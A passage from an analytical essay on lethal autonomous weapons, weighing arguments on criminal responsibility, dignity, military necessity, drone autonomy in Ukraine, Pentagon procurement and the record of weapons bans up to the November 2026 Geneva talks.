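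Criminal guilt also requires a state of mind. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, given that the operators chose "a target category, not a victim". But gunners who shell a town don't choose their victims by name either, and a court would ask what they were attacking. Here people chose a gas station in a city. If it served only civilians and the operators knew that, they deliberately attacked a civilian object, and letting software pick out the station's tanks would not excuse them. If it also fueled the army, the court would have to consider how much civilian harm the operators expected. A drone caused the deaths by flying into a building, which a piloted drone can also do. The strike is therefore a weak example of a crime for which no one can be found guilty.

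In a stronger example, an operator sends a well-tested drone to attack army fuel trucks, and it destroys a school bus instead. He neither intended nor foresaw this, so he has committed no war crime. His commander hasn't either, because a commander is criminally liable for his subordinates only if one of them has committed a crime. Heller accepts this but replies that the same gap in responsibility exists with human soldiers. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank is not a war criminal, even if he was grossly negligent. Heller concludes that what matters is whether machines will make these unpunishable errors more often than soldiers do. They might, if only because there would be so many more attacks.

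Critics also worry that if responsibility is spread among programmers, officers and manufacturers, nobody will be held responsible. Heller thinks that having more people involved can make a conviction more likely. If a weapon kills a group of policemen because its software can't tell police uniforms from army ones, the officer who launched it may not have known about the flaw, but a programmer who did know could be guilty of aiding the crime. The evidence may be harder to find. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when a jammed drone attacks behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what it detected. The computer in Zaporizhzhia did leave a record, but only because its makers had not encrypted it, and its list of target types doesn't show what the camera recorded in the last few seconds.

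The most serious gap in responsibility concerns recklessness, which falls between an honest mistake and a deliberate crime. An officer is reckless if he launches a poorly tested weapon over a city knowing that it could do something that would be a war crime. Heller notes that recklessness is sometimes enough for guilt under customary international law, but that the statute of the International Criminal Court limits direct responsibility to acts committed with intent and knowledge. The officer might therefore escape conviction there. States could close this gap by making such launches a crime. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants enforceable obligations for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. Hammes relies on the ordinary military rule and proposes no new law, so disciplining the officer would be left to his own army.

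### Trained weapons and mines

Hammes treats autonomous weapons as descendants of the mine, and Heller makes the same comparison with more care. The ICRC objects that users can't know in advance what such a weapon will hit. Heller replies that this was already true of the Captor and the Mark 46 torpedo, which has been in service since the early 1960s. A helicopter drops the torpedo after a sonar contact, and the torpedo then seeks out any submarine in range. Ground troops do something similar when they fire at a suspected position to make the enemy reveal himself.

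Schwarz and Renic reply that the Captor is not comparable to weapons that use AI to identify targets by much broader parameters. They are right about an important difference. A navy that lays a Captor doesn't know which submarine will set it off, but the designers chose the sound signatures that count as a match. Nobody writes such a rule for a weapon trained on images. Its software learns a pattern from many pictures of fuel tanks, which engineers can test but cannot fully read. The user doesn't know which fuel tank the weapon will hit and can't be sure what else it will classify as one. M. L. Cummings draws a similar distinction in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* between automated systems, which apply clear and repeatable rules to unambiguous sensor data, and autonomous ones, which must handle uncertainty in an unstructured world.

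A trained weapon can still be reliable, but confidence in it has to come from tests that resemble the battle. Schwarz and Renic cite research which found that slightly unfamiliar data can cause such systems to make errors. Heller's answer is Cummings's idea of "meaningful human certification". Under it, people decide before the fighting, when they are rested and have time, which targets are lawful and whether the weapon can attack them as lawfully as soldiers would. Heller prefers this to supervision during combat, when operators tend to trust the machine too much or too little and can't follow a swarm.

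Certification is close to what Hammes proposed in 2018 when he wrote that a human "starts the loop". It would also help assign responsibility, since an officer who launched an uncertified weapon could not easily plead ignorance. But certification takes time, and by 2023 Hammes was complaining about slow approvals.

### Respect for the person killed

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons passed every test and someone always answered for what they did. Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, argues that the rule against attacking civilians rests on respect for the humanity of one's enemies, which soldiers owe even to the people they are trying to kill. In his view, this respect is a relation between persons, and if a robot does the killing, no person has that relation to the victim.

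Sparrow also sees that the argument is weak if the robot is only a tool with which an officer kills somebody he can't identify, because the relation then holds between the officer and the victim. In that case, Sparrow argues that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, as it does in the treatment of the dead, and that death by robot may be degrading because people widely regard it that way. He admits that this is a weaker foundation than critics have sometimes claimed, but thinks it is strong enough to support a ban. He also concedes, in a passage Heller quotes, that if the weapons killed fewer noncombatants than human troops, there would be "a strong consequentialist case for their deployment".

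Heller's article gives a fuller version of Hammes's answer that human killing is often no better. The crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet never sees the people below. In "signature strikes", US drone crews killed groups of unidentified men whose characteristics resembled those of terrorists. The victim of a shell or missile usually can't know whether a person or a machine aimed it.

These examples are a problem for anyone who accepts high-altitude bombing but rejects autonomous weapons because they kill impersonally. They don't show that killing with autonomous weapons is respectful, and a consistent critic can say that signature strikes were wrong too.

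Another version of the objection concerns mercy. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers spotted a German so absorbed in the spring weather that he had forgotten to take cover, and they scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was annoyed because the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus wants a person to decide whether to fire, so that this choice remains possible. Heller sides with the sergeant because the law didn't require the soldiers to spare the German, and he might have gone on to kill others. Mercy of this kind has some value, but it is rare, and preserving the chance of it would be a poor reason to reject a weapon that spared many civilians.

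The 2025 exchange was mainly about that last possibility. Schwarz and Renic deny that critics think soldiers are good. They argue that the laws of war were written for flawed human beings who can understand what a death means, and that a machine that takes over a person's role in killing changes war even if it never "decides" anything as a person would. Heller asks whether they would still reject weapons that caused fewer civilian deaths and less needless suffering. He says he would join the campaign against killer robots if machines could never do better than soldiers, and accuses his critics of holding a view that no evidence could change.

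Schwarz and Renic don't say how many additional deaths they would accept to keep the decision human, so their moral objection is hard to weigh against Heller's position. This criticism is only partly fair, because they also predict that autonomous weapons will make war more violent and unstable, and evidence could refute that prediction as easily as Heller's own forecast.

Dignity is also a poor basis for the distinction the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want to draw between weapons that target people and weapons that target ships or radars. A sailor whose submarine is sunk by a Captor mine gets no more consideration than an infantryman hunted down by a drone. The crew die even though the mine's sensors detect a hull and not a human being. The distinction makes much more sense as a rule for avoiding mistakes, because civilians don't travel in attack submarines, but a man in a field may be a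 farmer or a soldier who has just dropped his rifle.

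## Military necessity and the record of weapons bans

A democracy could accept several of these moral objections and still feel obliged to build autonomous weapons if they are going to decide the next large war. Hammes predicted in 2023 that jamming and sheer numbers would push drones to full autonomy, that US procedure would be too slow, and that treaties would not stop the weapons. Three more years of war in Ukraine and much activity in Washington and Geneva make it possible to test these predictions.

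### Jamming, numbers and full autonomy

The pressures Hammes described have grown. His 2026 lecture slides put the number of cheap drones in Ukraine that year at over ten million. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, estimates that a strike by one small piloted drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who approves the attack. At that rate, a thousand drones in the air at once would need 3,000 to 6,000 people. CSIS thinks only software can solve this problem, which is close to what Hammes wrote.

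But an army can automate most of those jobs without handing over the choice of target. Suppose a thousand drones fly themselves to the front and each finds a possible target within the same ten minutes. If a person needs thirty seconds to check a picture and approve or refuse the attack, fifty people could handle them all. Thirty seconds may be too short for a careful decision, but even at three minutes each the army would need only 300 people. The number of drones is therefore a weak reason to remove the person, though it becomes a strong one where jamming also stops the pictures from getting back.

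Hammes's slides list another remedy for jamming, the fiber-optic drone, without comment. This drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. The cable carries the camera's picture to the pilot and the pilot's commands to the drone, so there is no radio signal to jam. The pilot sees the target almost until impact and can still turn the drone away from a man with his hands up. Russian units brought these drones into wide use in 2024, and Ukrainian units followed. The cable limits the drone's range to a few tens of kilometers at most, adds weight, and can snag or break. Each drone also needs its own pilot, so the number of pilots still limits how many drones can fly at once.

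Much of what Hammes calls autonomous in the slides may not meet the Pentagon's definition. He describes the FP-2, a Ukrainian drone with a 200-kilometer range, as autonomous against fixed targets and remotely controlled against moving ones. People presumably pick the fixed target before launch, in which case the drone is only flying itself and counts as semi-autonomous. The Bumblebee, the attack drone with the 70 percent hit rate, locks on from 1.6 kilometers away, but Hammes does not say whether a pilot or the software chooses the target. To show that autonomy was necessary, he would also need the hit rate of similar piloted drones under the same jamming. His best example is probably the Sting, a $2,500 interceptor that he credits with 33,000 kills in figures dated March 2026. It attacks other drones, so its operators have little time to act and there is nobody on board the target to kill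 by mistake.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test in about mid-2024 in which ten Ukrainian drones reportedly cut their communications near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without anyone's approval. The test became public only in June 2026. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), piloted drones flew over afterwards and found a couple of dead Russian soldiers. Kokhanovskyy inferred from the bodies that the autonomous drones had killed them.

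If he is right, full autonomy was possible in 2024, but the test doesn't show that the drones could tell combatants from civilians. They had instructions to attack any target in the area. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted by Castellanos-Jankiewicz. Any protection for civilians came from the people who chose the area, so the test was a case of Hammes's "human starts the loop" with a single, very crude limit. It was also a one-off, and a Ukrainian commander in InternetUA's report said his own pilots used only semi-autonomous drones. If jamming had left no alternative, Ukraine would have had strong reason to repeat the test often in the next two years, but nobody has reported that it did. One good reason for caution was the danger of hitting its own soldiers.

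CSIS writes that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning full autonomy on the drone itself, and that Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U. But later in the same paper, CSIS describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements are compatible only if "end-to-end" sets a higher standard. CSIS has in mind a machine that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and decides how to strike it. The Pentagon's definition is broader and includes a drone that follows a planned route and picks its own target at the end. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia may well have met the Pentagon's standard but not CSIS's.

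Hammes was right that armies would move toward autonomous weapons. But activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said that armies had used drones that strike independently only in select instances and had not deployed them widely. This weakens his claim that a country without autonomous weapons may lose. Since he wrote, Ukraine has held off a larger army with drones that people still mostly aim. His forecast may fit a war over Taiwan better, because drones would have to cross long stretches of sea, far beyond the reach of any control cable. Critics also object least to autonomous weapons in that setting, since the targets would mostly be ships.

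### What slowed the Pentagon

Hammes thought the approval process in Directive 3000.09 would make the United States fall behind. The Pentagon's Replicator program was the first test of this prediction. It aimed to deliver thousands of systems by August 2025 and missed that goal. The Pentagon kept many of the details secret, but the press reported deliveries in the hundreds.

It is hard to blame the review for this. The first weapon the Pentagon announced for Replicator was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition whose operator picks the target, and the directive does not require senior review for such a weapon. Three months after Hicks's speech, Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, was already reporting immense technological and personnel challenges. In January 2024, Hammes himself blamed an "iron triangle" of contractors, the Pentagon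 and Congress, which he told Outzen wanted to keep current weapons for as long as possible. He pointed out that forty-five of the fifty states help produce the F-35. Such resistance would slow cheap piloted drones just as much as autonomous ones.

CSIS blames software. Ukrainian units share a program called Delta, which volunteers started in 2016 as a digital map. It now keeps drones out of each other's way, helps tell friend from foe and carries live video. Each of the US services is building or adapting its own systems, and drone manufacturers add more. In May 2026 the Army brought contractors to Fort Carson for a sprint to make their systems work together.

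CSIS says the problem is not a lack of money, a claim that is more plausible for 2026 than for earlier years. Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, began late in 2025 with $225 million. At $35,000 each, the price Hammes gives for the American LUCAS attack drone, that would buy about 6,400 drones, while Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of mostly much cheaper ones every month. The fiscal year 2027 budget request for the group was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times its first budget. If Congress grants that much, it would remove the funding obstacle but would not solve the software problem.

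The review may still have done harm that leaves no public trace. A company that expects two rounds of senior approval may never propose an autonomous weapon, or may keep a human approval step in its design to avoid the review. But neither Hammes nor CSIS names a weapon that the review delayed.

By 2026 the urgency that Hammes found missing from Directive 3000.09 had come from elsewhere. On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year afterwards. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. CSIS wants the new version to cover software that assigns targets to many drones, as well as the drones themselves. That would be sensible, since such software can make the key decision about what to attack, but more systems would have to go through the directive's review process.

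Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has also reorganized the people in charge. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported his order to create a single manager for uncrewed systems. At the end of September he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described the next steps, which include a target for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Hammes's complaint about the directive would be stronger if finished weapons then had to wait for approval, but so far the shortage has been of finished weapons.

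### Bans that failed and bans that held

Hammes rejects treaties because he thinks weapons bans have repeatedly failed. His medieval example did fail, but it is weak evidence about treaties, which governments sign because each wants the others to comply. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, under Pope Innocent II, forbade the use of crossbows and bows against Christians. Hammes calls this a papal bull, though it was one of the council's canons. Christian rulers went on hiring crossbowmen, and Richard I of England, who employed many of them, died of a crossbow wound in 1199. But these rulers had made no bargain with each other, and the Church could threaten them with little more than excommunication.

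The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was a bargain of that kind, and it did better than Hammes allows. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped their total tonnage of battleships, limited the size of new ones and, with some exceptions, agreed to build none for ten years. They also scrapped many existing ships. A second treaty in 1930 extended the pause for the three largest navies, and the limits lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave. Hammes is right that naval competition continued, as navies turned to cruisers and aircraft carriers. But the treaties limited battleships for fourteen years, and a similar delay would give armies time to test autonomous weapons properly.

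The comparison also supports Hammes in a way he does not mention. Battleships were so expensive that every government that signed saved money. His claim is about "effective, affordable weapons", and governments would not have the same financial reason to ban cheap drones.

Chemical weapons have a more mixed record. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war, but Italy broke it in Ethiopia and Japan in China, both against enemies who could not retaliate with gas. Germany, Britain and the United States had large stocks of gas in the Second World War but did not use them against each other on the battlefield, probably more from fear of retaliation than from respect for the Protocol. Iraq used gas against Iran and against Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, and Syria used sarin in 2013. Yet nearly every state has joined the 1993 convention that bans even owning chemical weapons, and in 2023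 the United States destroyed the last of the members' declared stockpiles.

Land mines are the best recent evidence for Hammes's claim that governments put national security before a legal limit when they feel threatened. About 160 states belong to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, and its members have destroyed tens of millions of them. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, felt threatened enough to give notice in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in.

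The ban on blinding lasers comes closest to what campaigners want for autonomous weapons. Governments agreed to it in 1995, before armies had widely fielded such lasers, under the same UN convention that now covers the talks on autonomous weapons. The ban forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently, and there is no confirmed case of an army using one in battle since. But armies gave up little, because they kept lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs and had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier.

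Bans seem to hold when armies can do without the weapon and violations are hard to hide. It also helps if a state tempted to cheat expects its enemies to respond with the same weapon. Hammes could accept this, since he says only that national security overcomes limits on weapons with "decisive advantages". But that qualification makes his claim very hard to refute, because whenever a ban holds, he can reply that the weapon wasn't decisive.

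Autonomous weapons meet some of these conditions better than others. Piloted drones can substitute for autonomous drones that hunt soldiers, at least where a cable or radio link works. Cheating would be easy, because a forbidden drone and a permitted one may differ only in their software. Hammes says that many loitering munitions are one upgrade away from autonomy, which is a serious problem for any treaty because a government could obey the rules in peacetime and install the upgrade in the first week of a war. Investigators can learn something from wreckage, as they did in Ukraine, but only after the attack. A ban on weapons that target people would probably end up like the mine treaty, with many members, some important absentees, and withdrawals by states that feel threatened, but it could still protect a lot of people.

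### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had a chance to start writing such a treaty when they met in Geneva in the third week of November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots reported wide support in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block negotiations.

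Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced how the draft text weakened during the last night. He writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft would have committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Under the final decision, a group of government experts will elaborate an instrument, which may or may not be binding, and report back in 2028.

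According to Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026), the United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats also named Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel among the states that resisted binding rules. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", ABC News reported, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it pessimistically.

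Løvold concluded that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside this convention. The governments that wanted a mine ban did this when they gave up on the convention in 1996 and wrote their own treaty the next year. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined, and Russia and the United States would probably stay out.

The Geneva talks support Hammes's view that powerful states will not readily give up weapons they expect to need. But governments have not adopted a ban on autonomous weapons, so the talks are not another example of a ban that failed. A government that helps block binding rules is also in a poor position to cite their absence as proof that rules don't work.

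### Values, advantage and who gains from cheap drones

Seven years before Hammes's essay, the US Army officer Kevin Schieman attacked a blunter argument from military necessity. Brecher, Niemi and Hill had written that legal and ethical constraints on autonomous weapons put US forces at risk of "a decisive military disadvantage". In *Killer Robots*, Schieman (2016) called this a false choice between values and military relevance. He argued that if only might matters in the use of force, nothing separates the US military from a corrupt government's army or a criminal gang. He also doubted that dictatorships develop weapons faster than democracies, and argued that even if they did, that would be no reason to give up democracy.

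Hammes escapes part of this objection because he claims that morality requires the weapons and does not ask anyone to set morality aside. Schieman's practical doubts are a bigger problem for Hammes. Schieman saw no obvious advantage for fully autonomous weapons over semi-autonomous or supervised ones, partly because an enemy could interfere with them electronically. That reason now looks weak, since jamming has done the most harm to drones that depend on a pilot's radio link. But he also expected armies to need a mixture of systems with different degrees of autonomy, and Ukraine's army uses such a mixture. He thought slow acquisition was a bigger obstacle than the directive, and Replicator suggests he was right.

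Hammes's account of who benefits from cheap drones creates another difficulty for his argument. In his 2026 slides he writes that current trends favor non-state actors, who have little infrastructure to protect, and that projecting power abroad is becoming much more costly. He told Outzen that insurgents were increasingly able to strike at long range, as Yemen's Houthis had shown by attacking Saudi oil facilities. The United States has bases, ships and refineries all over the world that it could lose. If cheap autonomous weapons help its weaker enemies more than they help the United States, then Washington has a self-interested reason to want limits on everybody.

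Hammes may be wrong about who gains from autonomous weapons. *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone*, an article on Georgetown University's security studies site, names him among several scholars who expect autonomy to favor the weak, and argues that they have not done the analysis to support this. Insurgents may be unable to make or smuggle good drones in large numbers, or to get the data to train them for combat. Rich states that dread casualties could send machines in place of soldiers and use them to watch smuggling routes. Defenses also adapt. In the late nineteenth century, some French theorists expected cheap torpedo boats to make Britain's large warships too vulnerable to use, but navies responded with nets, quick-firing guns and a new type of ship, the destroyer. The article makes no forecast of its own. Ukraine has pushed back the Russian Black Sea Fleet with uncrewed boats,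 which is some evidence for Hammes's view, although Ukraine is a state and, unlike most insurgents, has factories and rich allies.

Even if Hammes is right about who gains, the United States would have no reason to give up autonomous weapons unilaterally. Insurgents would not sign a treaty, and anyone can buy many of the parts. Limits would help mainly by discouraging states from mass-producing and exporting finished weapons that insurgents could acquire or copy. A government can reasonably prefer that nobody has these weapons and still want them if its enemies do. The duty Hammes describes, to give citizens the weapons they need to win, applies only if the enemy already has autonomous weapons or soon will. A government's duty to protect its soldiers also includes making a serious attempt to keep such weapons out of the enemy's hands.
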